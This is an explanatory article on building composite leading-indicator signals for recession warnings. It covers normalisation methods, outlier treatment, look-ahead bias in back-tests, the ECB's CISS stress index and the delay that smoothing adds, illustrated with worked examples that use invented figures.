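# Combining Leading Indicators into One Signal: Normalisation, Smoothing, Weights and Ensembles

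## What a combined signal is and how one is built

A leading indicator is a data series that tends to turn before the event or series a forecaster wants to predict. For example, new orders for machinery usually fall before factories cut production, and traces of a virus in sewage can rise before hospital admissions do. A composite signal combines several leading indicators into a single series. Forecasters use it mainly as a warning. When it passes a chosen threshold, they raise an alarm for the target event, such as a recession, a financial crisis or a new epidemic wave.

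Economists have the longest record of combining indicators. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a system of composite leading indicators since the 1970s, and the Conference Board, an American business research group, publishes one for the United States. *Leading Indicators* (Marcellino, 2006), a standard guide, covers how to choose and filter indicators, build the composite, forecast with it and evaluate the forecast.

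An indicator is leading only in relation to a reference series. Gyomai and Guidetti (2012), in *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators*, describe how the OECD compares each candidate's peaks and troughs with those of its reference series, which since April 2012 has been gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. A candidate is leading if it typically turns more than two months before the reference series, coincident if it turns within two months either way, and lagging if it turns later. The OECD looks for leads that average six to nine months and vary little from one turning point to the next. It also requires an economic reason for the lead.

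### Who dates US recessions

Judging whether an alarm came early or late requires a date for the event itself. The Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private nonprofit organisation, dates US recessions. Its *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* describes a recession as a significant decline in activity, spread across the economy and lasting more than a few months. The committee looks for the month in which activity peaked and treats the following month as the first of the recession. It consults six monthly series, including payroll employment, industrial production and personal income, and has no fixed rule for weighting them.

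The committee deliberately waits until it is confident that a recession has occurred and it has enough data to avoid a major correction later, as the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* explains. Since 1980 it has announced peaks 4 to 12 months after the fact, and troughs 8 to 21 months after. Some authors count from the first month of the recession instead of the peak, which shortens the delays for peaks by one month, to 3 to 11 months with a mean of 6.3. In 1991 and 2020 the recession was already over when the committee announced that it had begun. The latest peak in its chronology is February 2020, so every alarm for a later recession counts as false for now.

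### Why one indicator misleads

Zarnowitz (1992), in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, gives several reasons not to rely on a single leading indicator. Most of the month-to-month movement in a leading series is noise, because the sensitive series that lead the cycle also react to strikes, foreign wars and other passing disturbances. Recessions differ in their causes, so an indicator that worked in one downturn may barely move before the next. An indicator can also give a false signal, because trouble in one industry can drag that industry's figures down to recession levels while the rest of the economy carries on, and the NBER does not count a slump in a single sector as a recession.

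Indicators are also revised, because statistical agencies publish early figures from incomplete returns and correct them for months or years afterwards. *Business Cycle Indicators* (2026), from the economics blog Econbrowser, reports that in September 2026 US real personal income excluding government transfers went from below its January 2025 level in one release to 1.6% above it in the next. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) reports that in November the annual revision cut the growth of industrial production since January 2025 by about 1.4 percentage points, while a new estimate raised annualised GDP growth by 0.9 points. Whether someone following only one of these two series became more or less optimistic that month would have depended on which one they followed.

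*Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2026) draws on earlier work by the economist James Hamilton to describe how the GDP figures for 2001 changed. The data available in January 2002 gave no clear sign of a recession, but by the end of that year the revised data showed GDP falling for three quarters in a row. The NBER now writes that the 2001 recession did not include even two consecutive quarterly declines, so the figures must have changed again.

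Rules that rest on one indicator have a mixed record. The Congressional Research Service's *Defining Recession* (2024) reports results for several of them over the eight US recessions since 1970. The Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019, signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous twelve months. It picked up all eight recessions, though only once they had begun, and gave one false alarm. An inverted yield curve, meaning short-term interest rates above long-term ones, gave some advance warning but missed more recessions than the Sahm rule did when the agency looked only one quarter ahead. With a window of twelve months, the yield curve predicted all eight and gave no false alarms, so a rule's measured accuracy depends a good deal on what counts as a correct prediction.

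A model with a respectable long-run record can also be badly wrong at times. Michaillat cites a yield-curve model whose recession probability peaked at 50% in April 2007, then fell to 0.1% on 20 August 2008, in the eighth month of the Great Recession.

A combined signal may not do better than its components. Pooling helps only to the extent that the indicators err at different times. In August 2024 the Sahm rule and the yield curve both pointed to a recession, but the NBER has not dated one, so an alarm that required both would also have been wrong. Pooling also doesn't prevent revisions. Zarnowitz reports scores from 0 to 100 for US indicators over 1947–80. The leading index scored 100 for smoothness, compared with an average of 68 for its twelve components, but 0 for revisions, compared with an average of 65. Some components arrived too late for the first release, so the index changed a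 month later when they were added.

### Three indicators over eight months

This example uses invented figures. A forecaster watches three series for signs of a recession. Jobless claims are the number of new applicants for unemployment insurance, in thousands. The orders index comes from a survey of manufacturers, and a reading above 50 means more firms report rising orders than falling ones. The yield spread is a long-term interest rate minus a short-term one, in percentage points.

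| Month | Jobless claims | Orders index | Yield spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 54 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 214 | 55 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 208 | 52 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 220 | 53 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 226 | 50 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 240 | 48 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 236 | 49 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 252 | 46 | 0.2 |
| Past range | 200 to 300 | 40 to 60 | −1 to 2 |
| Bad sign | rising | falling | falling |

There is an economic reason to expect each series to lead. According to the Conference Board's *Description of Components*, new claims respond to business conditions faster than total employment or unemployment does, and orders come before the production that fills them. The spread reflects monetary policy and financial conditions, and has been most reliable as a recession indicator when it turned negative.

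All three indicators worsen over the eight months, but rarely at the same time. In month 2, claims and the spread worsen while orders improve. In month 3, claims and the spread improve while orders worsen. All three worsen together only in months 6 and 8, and in month 7 claims and orders improve. Two sensible people could look at this table and disagree about when to worry. A fixed procedure with six steps settles that question in advance.

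1. Choose the indicators and give them the same direction. Zarnowitz lists the questions that the NBER has asked of a candidate: how important its role in the business cycle is, how well the figures measure what they should, how consistently the series has led, how regularly it has followed the ups and downs of the economy, how smooth it is, and how promptly it appears. Direction matters because rising claims would otherwise cancel falling orders in an average. The Conference Board reverses claims, so that a rise in its index is good news. For an alarm it is handier to reverse orders and the spread, so that a higher number always means more danger.

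2. Normalise, that is, rescale the indicators so that their units no longer matter. The plain average of the first month's figures, 210, 54 and 1.4, is about 88, and nearly all of that is claims. A swing in the spread from one end of its past range to the other would move this average by a single point. The past ranges in the table allow the forecaster to put every reading on a scale from 0 (as good as it has been) to 1 (as bad as it has been).

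3. Smooth. A running average over recent months damps the noise, so that a reversal like the one in month 7 counts for less. It also mixes old news with new and can make the alarm later.

4. Weight and combine. The simplest composite signal is an average with equal weights. A forecaster who trusts one series more can give it a larger share, or can replace the average with a different rule, such as taking the lowest of the three values.

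5. Set a threshold. Here it is 0.45 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the alarm goes off in the first month in which the composite signal reaches it.

6. Test the result on events that had no influence on the earlier choices. In a pseudo-out-of-sample test, the forecaster fits the method on data up to some past date and scores it on what followed. Michaillat, for instance, selects recession rules on data that end in December 1972 and then scores them on the recession of 1973–75. An honest test also uses real-time data, the figures available on the date of the forecast, because later revisions would give the method knowledge that nobody had.

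The order of smoothing and normalising is partly a matter of convention. With fixed ranges like those in the table and a plain moving average, either order gives the same result, because the average of the rescaled values equals the rescaled average. The order matters when the scale is calculated from the smoothed data. The OECD, for example, smooths first, then divides each filtered series by its own typical deviation from the mean.

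### Alarms and errors

A composite signal with a threshold is a classifier, a rule that uses data to choose a label, here "recession" or "no recession". Some classifiers give a probability instead. A false positive is an alarm with no event, and a false negative is a missed event. Lowering the threshold makes false negatives rarer and alarms earlier, but also produces more false positives.

An alarm can also be right but badly timed. Michaillat measures timing by subtracting the alarm's date from the recession's start date. A positive result is a lead, and a negative result is a delay. For a recession that starts in May, an alarm in March has a two-month lead and an alarm in July has a two-month delay.

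This lead differs from the lead of an indicator and is usually shorter. The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in November* gives the US leading index a lead of around seven months, measured at turning points. But nobody knows on the day an index turns that it has turned. The forecaster has to wait for the next figures, and then for the signal to move from its turning point to the threshold. Each month of waiting shortens the seven-month lead by a month.

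### Two levels of pooling

In the six steps, the forecaster combines the indicators first and then reaches one verdict. A forecaster could instead reach a verdict on each indicator and combine the verdicts. In the example, the forecaster would set separate thresholds for claims, orders and the spread, and raise an alarm when, say, two of the three are past their thresholds. If the verdicts were probabilities rather than yes or no, the forecaster would average the three.

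Stock and Watson (2010), in *Indicators for Dating Business Cycles*, call merging the indicators first "aggregate then date", and merging the verdicts "date then aggregate". Huang and Lee (2010), in *To Combine Forecasts or to Combine Information?*, draw a similar line between forecasting models. Suppose two predictors, *x*₁ and *x*₂, both carry information about next month's value of *y*. Combining information means estimating one equation that contains both:

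*y* = *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + error

Combining forecasts means estimating one equation with *x*₁ alone and another with *x*₂ alone, and then averaging the two forecasts with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂:

forecast = *w*₁ × (forecast from *x*₁) + *w*₂ × (forecast from *x*₂)

Huang and Lee prove that the joint equation, which uses all the predictors at once, forecasts at least as well as the average of the small models when the equation is correct and the record is long enough. With a short record, a noisy target or two predictors that largely duplicate each other, the average can forecast better, even if the joint equation is the true one. These results do not apply directly to a composite signal with equal weights, which has no coefficients to estimate and so avoids much of the trouble a large equation has with short records.

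The two levels can also be used together. Michaillat builds classifiers that are each based on a composite of unemployment and job vacancies, and averages their recession probabilities when there are several.

For recessions, the evidence on which level works better depends on the task. Stock and Watson applied both approaches to 270 monthly US series from 1959 to 2009, and the resulting dates were mostly within about a month of each other. However, they were dating past turning points and took it as known that each episode contained one. Eraslan and Nöller (2020), in *Recession probabilities falling from the STARs*, took on the harder task of forecasting recession probabilities from the data available at the time, using more than a hundred US series. Combining the forecasts from individual indicators clearly beat forecasting from a single aggregate, although the test ran from 2000 to mid-2019,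 a period with only two US recessions.

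## Putting indicators on a common scale

The standard guide to normalisation is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). It is mostly about comparing countries, whereas a forecaster compares the months of a single series, but the same formulas apply. If every indicator is already a percentage of the same group of firms, the OECD advises against normalising them, because rescaling would hide what the percentages mean.

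### Direction and trend

In the JRC training slides *Step 4*, Del Sorbo (2019) reverses an indicator by subtracting each value from the maximum before rescaling. In data on deaths from infectious diseases, the maximum is 1,210, so Austria's 6 becomes 1,204. This is equivalent to using one minus the min-max score or changing the sign of the z-score. Taking the reciprocal, 1/*x*, is a poor way to reverse an indicator that can cross zero, because it can push close readings far apart. Yield spreads of 0.1 and −0.1, for example, would become 10 and −10.

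A long-run trend can also distort an indicator's scaled values. If the labour force doubles over several decades, the same degree of economic trouble produces about twice as many jobless claims, so a claims series in thousands will drift towards the top of its range even if conditions are no worse. The simplest remedy is to divide by a measure of size. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* suggests population or GDP.

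Another remedy is to measure the distance from a recent peak. Holló, Kremer and Lo Duca (2012), in *CISS*, the paper that introduced the European Central Bank's index of financial stress, treat share prices this way:

loss = 1 − (today's price index ÷ its highest value in the past two years)

An index at 80 after a peak of 100 has a loss of 0.20, and so does an index at 8,000 after a peak of 10,000. But if the first index stays at 80 for more than two years, the old peak drops out of the window and the loss returns to zero, even though the index has not recovered.

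A forecaster can also fit a trend line and keep only the deviations from it. In a back-test, the forecaster must fit the line only to data available at the forecast date, because later values would otherwise affect it. Eight months are too few to show a trend, so the running example omits this step.

### The methods and their weak points

**Min-max normalisation** gives a value's position between a chosen minimum and maximum:

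score = (*x* − min) ÷ (max − min)

Claims in month 6 were 240 thousand and their past range was 200 to 300, so the score is (240 − 200) ÷ 100 = 0.40. For orders and the spread, where a fall is the bad sign, the numerator becomes max − *x*. Orders of 48 score (60 − 48) ÷ 20 = 0.60, and a spread of 0.5 scores (2 − 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.50. The method is popular partly because its scores are easy to explain. Its weakness is that the scale depends entirely on the highest and lowest past values, which are the two observations most likely to be errors or freak events.

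**The z-score** measures the distance from the mean in standard deviations:

*z* = (*x* − mean) ÷ standard deviation

If the eight months in the example were the entire record, claims would have a mean of 225.75 and a standard deviation of 14.7, and month 6 would have a z-score of 14.25 ÷ 14.7 = 0.97. Every observation now helps to set the scale. But a z-score has no upper limit, so one extreme reading can dominate an average of several indicators. Del Sorbo points out that one outlier distorts a min-max scale as much as several of the same size would, while each additional outlier distorts z-scores further.

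**Mean absolute deviation** replaces the standard deviation with the average distance from the mean, ignoring signs:

score = (*x* − mean) ÷ mean of |*x* − mean|

For claims, the average distance from the mean is 12.75, so month 6 scores 1.12. The OECD lists this as the method for cyclical indicators and adds 100 to the result to make an index. An extreme value still shifts the mean, but it inflates the divisor less than it would inflate a standard deviation, because the formula does not square the deviations.

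**Distance to a reference value** is a ratio:

score = *x* ÷ reference value

With month 1 as the reference, claims in month 6 score 240 ÷ 210 = 1.14, or 14% above the starting point. But a ratio depends on where the unit has its zero. The OECD illustrates this with an invented index that averages temperature and humidity in two countries, each divided by the leading country's value. From 2003 to 2004, one country's score rises by a few hundred-thousandths if temperatures are in Celsius and falls by less than three ten-thousandths if they are in Fahrenheit. These changes are tiny, but the choice of unit should not alter their direction. Min-max scores and z-scores avoid this problem because they subtract one value from another, which cancels the constant added when converting units. Ratios would suit the yield spread even less, because it can be close to zero or negative. A spread of 0.5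 scores 5 against a reference month with a spread of 0.1, but −5 if the reference is −0.1.

**Ranks** keep only the order of the observations. The empirical distribution function turns a rank into a number between 0 and 1:

*F*(*x*) = number of observations no greater than *x* ÷ number of observations

Seven of the eight claims figures are 240 or lower, so month 6 scores 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875. Some users divide by one more than the number of observations, which gives 0.78 here and keeps the highest value just below 1. Ranks discard the distances between values, so a new record scores 1 whether it slightly exceeds the old one or doubles it.

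The table below shows how an extreme value affects each method's scores. As before, the eight months are the whole record, so the min-max range is 208 to 252. The last column gives the score for the same month if claims in month 8 had been 700 instead of 252.

| Method | Claims in month 6 (240) | If month 8 had been 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| z-score | 0.97 | −0.26 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 1.12 | −0.40 |
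| Ratio to month 1 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Empirical distribution function | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The indicator's value for month 6 is the same in the last column, but its z-score falls from about one standard deviation above the average to somewhat below the average. The rank doesn't change, and neither does the ratio, because it uses only the two months it compares.

A threshold that suits one scale will not suit another. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average about one half in a typical month, and an alarm set at 0.45 would go off constantly. If the forecaster ranked all three indicators over the eight months and averaged the results, the average would reach 0.48 in month 4. A threshold of 0.45 would then raise the alarm two months earlier than min-max scores do, but this would not be a gain in foresight.

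### How one old crisis delays the alarm

Min-max normalisation with the past ranges given earlier produces the following danger scores. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a forecaster whose records go back further and include one crisis in which claims reached 700 thousand.

| Month | Claims | Orders | Spread | Average | Claims, maximum 700 | Average, maximum 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
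| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.173 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.230 | 0.028 | 0.193 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.227 | 0.016 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.317 | 0.040 | 0.263 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.387 | 0.052 | 0.317 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | **0.500** | 0.080 | 0.393 |
| 7 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.470 | 0.072 | 0.374 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.607 | 0.104 | **0.468** |

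With the original ranges, the average first passes the 0.45 threshold in month 6. With the old crisis in the record, the month-6 average is only 0.393 and the alarm doesn't sound until month 8. Both forecasters use the same current data, equal weights and the same threshold, so the two-month delay comes from a single observation in a crisis that may be decades old.

### Normalisation as hidden weighting

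Even with equal weights, a one-unit change in one indicator can move the average more than a one-unit change in another. On a min-max scale, a one-unit change moves an indicator's score by 1 ÷ range. With the original ranges, a thousand extra claims add 0.01 to the claims score, a one-point fall in orders adds 0.05 to the orders score, and a fall of one percentage point in the spread adds 0.33 to the spread score. The forecaster has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, that one point on the orders index matters as much as 5,000 claims. If the maximum for claims rises to 700,000, that point matters as much as 25,000 claims.

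Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues, in *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators*, studied this effect in 2024 in indexes that rank countries. They write the equivalence as

old score × old weight = new score × new weight

and illustrate it with carbon emissions. Suppose one country emits 8 tons and another 3, and the scale runs from 0 points at 8 tons to 100 points at 3 tons. With a weight of 0.25, the cleaner country gains 25 points on the other. If the designers decide that only zero emissions deserve 100 points, the same gap of 5 tons is worth 62.5 points, and the weight has to rise to 0.4 to keep the advantage at 25.

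They then changed the limits in two real indexes, keeping the data and the official weights the same. The Environmental Performance Index ranks 180 countries on 40 indicators. One of these, a measure of habitat for biodiversity, has limits of 0 and 1, but the actual values run only from 0.252 to 0.786. Using the lowest and highest actual values as limits nearly doubles the effect of each unit on the score. Some countries moved by as many as four places in the overall ranking and nine within the part of the index that covers ecosystems.

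The other index measures the digital development of European Union countries. Its limit for the share of firms that use artificial intelligence was 75%, although the leader, Denmark, had reached only 24%. Kelemen and colleagues lowered the limit to 39%, and Denmark overtook Finland for first place. Resetting the limits of all 33 indicators to the observed extremes produced 11 changes in the ranking. The most disruptive limits found by a computer search dropped Belgium from 16th to 21st.

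These results probably overstate the usual effect of choosing limits carelessly. The habitat measure was the one where a small adjustment had the largest effect, and the computer search was designed to find problems. Still, the study lists 17 indexes that use such limits, including the Human Development Index.

New limits can also lower the whole signal. If they lower every country's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but a composite signal that falls by that amount may no longer reach its alarm threshold. In the running example, the new limits change both the weights and the level of the signal. Raising the maximum for claims from 300 to 700 divides the claims score by five. The new average therefore equals the old scores with weights of 1/11 for claims and 5/11 for each of the others, all multiplied by 11/15. The new weights on their own would give 0.433 in month 5 and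 0.536 in month 6, so the signal would still reach the 0.45 threshold in month 6. The whole two-month delay comes from multiplying the signal by 11/15 without changing the threshold. Reducing the threshold by the same factor, to 0.33, brings the alarm back to month 6, so a forecaster who changes a range has to set the threshold again.

Other scales imply different weights. Z-scores weight each unit of an indicator by 1 ÷ its standard deviation, so small movements in a series that rarely moves become large scores. Scaling by the mean absolute deviation has a similar effect. Much of an irregular series' average deviation is noise, so its cyclical movements count for less in the composite. The OECD notes that smoothing the series first reduces this effect.

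With ranks, the effect of a one-unit change in an indicator depends on how many readings in the record lie near that level. In the eight months of the example, a rise in claims from 208 to 220 passes two other readings and lifts the rank score from 0.125 to 0.5. A rise from 252 to 700 would leave the score unchanged because it passes no other reading.

The forecaster still has to choose explicit weights, but a weight such as one third has no definite meaning until they also state the scale of the indicators.

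### Fixed, expanding and rolling ranges

The forecaster must also decide which part of the record supplies the minimum and maximum, or the mean and standard deviation.

A fixed range is set from a chosen base period and does not change. A claims figure of 240 scores 0.40 both this year and in ten years' time, so scores from different dates are comparable and past scores need no revision. The drawback is that new readings can fall outside the range. With a maximum of 300, claims of 700 would score 5, which would put the average of three indicators above 1.6 even if the other two scored 0. The forecaster can cap scores at 1 or leave generous room at the top of the range, as in the European digital index. But an indicator counts for less until its readings move into that extra room, as also happened in that index.

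An expanding range uses all data up to the present and grows when a new extreme arrives. The forecaster can calculate each month's score once and leave it fixed. The published history is then stable, but the same reading can have different scores at different dates. A reading of 240, for example, would score 0.40 before the crisis and 0.08 after it. Alternatively, the forecaster can recalculate the whole history each time the range grows, which the OECD says is necessary to keep old and new scores comparable. This can remove past alarms. If claims reach 700 in month 12, the composite for month 6, published at the time as 0.500 with an alarm, becomes 0.393 without one. Someone who downloads the series a year later will conclude that the first alarm came in month 8.

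A rolling range covers a fixed period, say the latest ten years. It adapts when the economy changes permanently, and an old crisis eventually stops affecting it. But the effect ends abruptly when the crisis drops out of the window. If that happens in month 6 of the example, the maximum for claims falls from 700 to 300, the composite jumps from 0.393 to 0.500 and the alarm goes off, partly because of an event ten years earlier. The range also narrows after ten quiet years, so a modest setback looks like a severe one.

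Back-tests often contain a subtler mistake, which is look-ahead bias from normalisation. An analyst downloads the complete record, normalises each indicator by its overall minimum and maximum, and then checks when the alarm would have gone off. The scores for early months then depend on extremes that came later. The bias can remain even when the analyst fits everything else on past data only.

The bias can make the back-test's alarm too late or too early. If a later crisis raises the maximum for claims to 700, the alarm comes two months after the real one. If claims instead fall to 150 in a later boom, the full-record range becomes 150 to 300, and claims in month 5 score 0.51 instead of 0.26. The composite for that month rises from 0.387 to 0.469, so the back-test reports an alarm in month 5, one month before the forecaster of the day would have seen it.

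The solution is to recalculate the normalisation at every date in the test, including any means, standard deviations, ranks and trends, using only the figures available on that date. This takes more computing. It also leaves little data for setting a scale in the first years of the test, so a cautious analyst reserves the start of the record for that purpose alone.

Chavleishvili and Kremer (2021), in *Measuring Systemic Financial Stress and its Risks for Growth*, show how much z-scores can depend on the period used to calculate the mean and standard deviation. Their example uses the Ted spread, the gap between the interest rate banks charge one another and the rate on US Treasury bills, from 2002 to 2011. When they calculated each z-score from the data up to that date, the series had several peaks of stress before the global financial crisis. When they used the mean and standard deviation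 of all ten years, most of those peaks almost disappeared, because the crisis had increased the standard deviation. The differences were much smaller when they used ranks. They chose a short sample to make the problem visible, and it would be less severe with a longer record.

### Outliers

Winsorising, the usual treatment for extreme values, replaces an outlier with the next highest or next lowest value in the data. A related treatment limits values to a range between two percentiles. The Environmental Sustainability Index, for instance, raises values below the 2.5th percentile to that level and lowers values above the 97.5th percentile to that level. The OECD recommends dealing with outliers before normalising.

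The European Commission's guide uses skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis, which measures how heavy its tails are, to identify indicators that may need treatment. An indicator is a candidate if its skewness is above 2.0 in absolute value and its kurtosis is above 3.5, or if its kurtosis is above 10 whatever its skewness. These limits use the kurtosis scale common in software, where a normal distribution scores 0 instead of 3. The guide advises plotting the data first.

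In the example with 700 in month 8, the eight claims figures have a skewness of about 2.8 and a kurtosis of about 7.9, which exceed both joint limits. Winsorising replaces 700 with 240, the next highest value. In a similar example from *Outlier Treatment*, the manual for the composite-indicator software COINr, changing one point was enough to lower the skewness to 1.71 and the kurtosis to 1.82.

The Joint Research Centre's *Step 3* recommends treating as few observations as possible and winsorising only when there are few outliers. It notes that rank-based methods don't need this treatment. *Data processing*, a guide from the United Nations refugee agency (UNHCR), tells analysts to winsorise up to five points and, if that isn't enough, to restore the original data and take logarithms instead.

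These rules suit a table of countries better than a record of crises, because an outlying country is usually a single point and a crisis lasts several months. If the claims record contains one reading of 700 and the next highest is 300, winsorising restores the range of 200 to 300 and the alarm returns to month 6. If the crisis produced readings of 700, 650 and 600, winsorising one of them only lowers the maximum to 650, and the month-6 composite is still below 0.40. The forecaster would have to overwrite all three readings to bring the maximum back to 300. Taking logarithms doesn't return the alarm to month 6 either. With a maximum of 700, it raises the month-6 claims score from 0.08 to about 0.15, which still leaves the alarm in month 8. Logarithms also don't work for a yield spread, which can be negative.

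A forecaster may not want to remove extreme values at all. They may be a nuisance when comparing countries, but they may be exactly what a warning system is meant to detect. A reasonable compromise is to winsorise only the past values that set the range, and either leave the current reading untouched or cap its score at 1. The winsorising limits must also come from past data, or the test will use information from the future.

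### Why the European Central Bank's stress index uses ranks

The Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress (CISS), which central banks use, shows how these choices fit together. It measures current strain in the financial system, so it is a coincident indicator that a forecaster would use as one input among others. The original version combines 15 weekly series for the euro area, three from each of five parts of the financial system: the money market, the bond market, the share market, banks and other intermediaries, and foreign exchange. All 15 rise with stress. The designers reversed any raw series that falls with stress, such as the correlation between share and bond returns.

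Most earlier stress indexes used z-scores. Holló and colleagues rejected z-scores because they implicitly assume normally distributed data and are sensitive to extreme values. Measures of stress are clearly not normally distributed. Market volatility, for example, is low most of the time and occasionally extremely high. A long crisis adds many extreme values in a short time, which changes the mean and standard deviation and stretches the scale. An episode that the index had marked as a crisis can then stop looking like one, which Holló and colleagues call reclassifying events.

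They replaced each reading with its value on the empirical distribution function and gave tied readings the average of their ranks. They ranked the data up to January 2002 all together, then added one week at a time, so that each new score depended only on the record to date. For some series, this initial period contained just 157 weeks. When they compared these scores with ranks from the full sample, most differences were small and the largest were modest.

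Chavleishvili and Kremer also argue that two series with the same mean and standard deviation can have very different distributions, so a z-score of 3 may be common in one and unheard of in the other. Replacing values with ranks gives every series the same distribution, spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Holló and colleagues accept the loss of information about size as a trade-off of using ranks. This loss matters in a warning system because the first week that breaks a series' record scores 1, and the series' score cannot rise further however much worse things become. In calm times, ranks spread ordinary movements across the whole scale. Chavleishvili and Kremer report that Illing and Liu, who built a pioneering stress index for Canada in 2006, compared ranks with z-scores and found that z-scores matched known crises better. Ranks are a good choice for someone who needs a history that stays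 stable as new data arrive, but the case that they detect crises better is weaker.

After ranking, the CISS takes the plain mean of the three series in each part of the system. It then combines the five results in the way an investor calculates the risk of a portfolio:

CISS = sum over all pairs *i*, *j* of *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ × *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ × *ρ*ᵢⱼ

Here *s* is the stress in one part of the system, *w* is that part's weight and *ρ* is the current correlation between two parts. The sum includes each part paired with itself, with a correlation of 1. The correlations come from a running average in which the weight on older data shrinks by 7% a week, so they can change within a few weeks.

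Suppose that all five parts have a weight of 0.2 and a stress level of 0.8. If they are perfectly correlated, the CISS is 0.64. If they are uncorrelated, it is 0.128, because only the five pairings of a part with itself remain. A plain average would be 0.8 in both cases. High correlation alone does not raise the index much. If the parts are perfectly correlated but each has a stress level of 0.2, the CISS is only 0.04. The index is meant to pick out stress that has spread across the whole system. Chavleishvili and Kremer (2025), in *CISS of death*, note that financial conditions have particularly strong effects on the economy when distress is already high.

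In the original version, the weights depend on how strongly stress in each part has affected industrial production. The newer daily version gives all the series equal weights, partly because many people found the earlier weights arbitrary. It also drops the five intermediate means and uses the correlations between all 15 series directly. According to the ECB, it now covers the euro area, the United States, the United Kingdom and China.

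## Smoothing out noise and what it costs in delay

Smoothing reduces false alarms but delays true ones. Simple algebra shows how much noise each method removes and how much delay it adds.

### Two ways to average over time

A simple moving average is the plain mean of the latest *n* readings. For three months:

*M*(*t*) = [*x*(*t*) + *x*(*t*−1) + *x*(*t*−2)] ÷ 3

Exponential smoothing instead updates a running value each month:

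*S*(*t*) = *a* × *x*(*t*) + (1 − *a*) × *S*(*t*−1)

Here *x*(*t*) is the new reading, *S*(*t*−1) is last month's smoothed value, and *a* is a constant above 0 and no greater than 1. If *a* is 1, there is no smoothing. Substituting the formula into itself gives the weight on each past reading:

*S*(*t*) = *a* × *x*(*t*) + *a*(1 − *a*) × *x*(*t*−1) + *a*(1 − *a*)² × *x*(*t*−2) + …

With *a* = 0.5, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Weisstein's *Exponential Smoothing* also includes a term for the starting value. This term soon becomes negligible with *a* = 0.5, but with *a* = 0.1 the starting value still has 48% of the weight after seven updates.

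### How much noise goes and how much delay comes

Suppose that each reading is a true value plus noise, and that the noise is independent from month to month and always has the same variance. The variance of a weighted sum of independent terms is their common variance times the sum of the squared weights. A moving average has *n* weights of 1/*n*, so the share of the noise variance that remains is

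*n* × (1/*n*)² = 1/*n*

For exponential smoothing, the squared weights form a geometric series:

*a*² × [1 + (1 − *a*)² + (1 − *a*)⁴ + …] = *a*² ÷ [1 − (1 − *a*)²] = *a* ÷ (2 − *a*)

The average age of the data measures the delay. If the newest reading has an age of 0, the average age in a moving average is

[0 + 1 + … + (*n* − 1)] ÷ *n* = (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

and in exponential smoothing it is

*a* × [(1 − *a*) + 2(1 − *a*)² + 3(1 − *a*)³ + …] = (1 − *a*) ÷ *a*

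If the true value rises by the same amount every month, the smoothed value lags behind it by exactly the average age. With an average age of one month, the smoothed series shows last month's level.

The two methods have the same average age when (1 − *a*) ÷ *a* = (*n* − 1) ÷ 2, which gives *a* = 2 ÷ (*n* + 1). With this value, the share of noise variance that remains, *a* ÷ (2 − *a*), equals 1/*n*, so both methods also remove the same amount of noise. A three-month average corresponds to *a* = 0.5. Both leave a third of the noise variance and have an average age of one month.

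Noise is often correlated from month to month. If a strike or a bad winter affects several months in a row, averaging those months cancels less of it. For example, if the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring months and 0.25 between months two apart, a three-month average leaves 61% of the variance, compared with 33% if the noise were independent. Averaging three indicators with independent and equally large noise also leaves a third of the variance, but adds no delay.

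### What smoothing does to the alarm

The table shows both methods applied to the average danger score from the running example, using the original ranges. Exponential smoothing starts at the first month's value of 0.200.

| Month | Unsmoothed | Three-month average | Exponential smoothing, *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | – | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.230 | – | 0.215 |
| 3 | 0.227 | 0.219 | 0.221 |
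| 4 | 0.317 | 0.258 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.310 | 0.328 |
| 6 | **0.500** | 0.401 | 0.414 |
| 7 | 0.470 | **0.452** | 0.442 |
| 8 | 0.607 | 0.526 | **0.524** |

The unsmoothed signal crosses the threshold of 0.45 in month 6, the three-month average in month 7 and the exponentially smoothed signal in month 8. The two smoothed signals have the same average age, but that guarantees equal delays only when the series rises in a straight line, and this one doesn't. In month 7, the moving average gives a third of the weight to each of months 5, 6 and 7. Exponential smoothing gives half the weight to month 7, but it also gives a combined eighth to months 1 to 4, when the signal was much lower, which keeps the smoothed signal below the threshold at 0.442.

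Exponential smoothing can be faster than the three-month average with a different path or threshold. If a signal jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the three-month average rises to 0.33, 0.67 and 1, while exponential smoothing rises to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94. Exponential smoothing therefore raises the alarm a month earlier at a threshold of 0.4 and a month later at a threshold of 0.9.

Smoothing delays the alarm, but it can also prevent a false one. If a storm closes workplaces in month 3 and pushes jobless claims to 300 thousand for that month alone, the unsmoothed signal jumps to 0.533 and gives a false alarm. That month, the three-month average reaches only 0.321 and the exponentially smoothed signal reaches 0.374.

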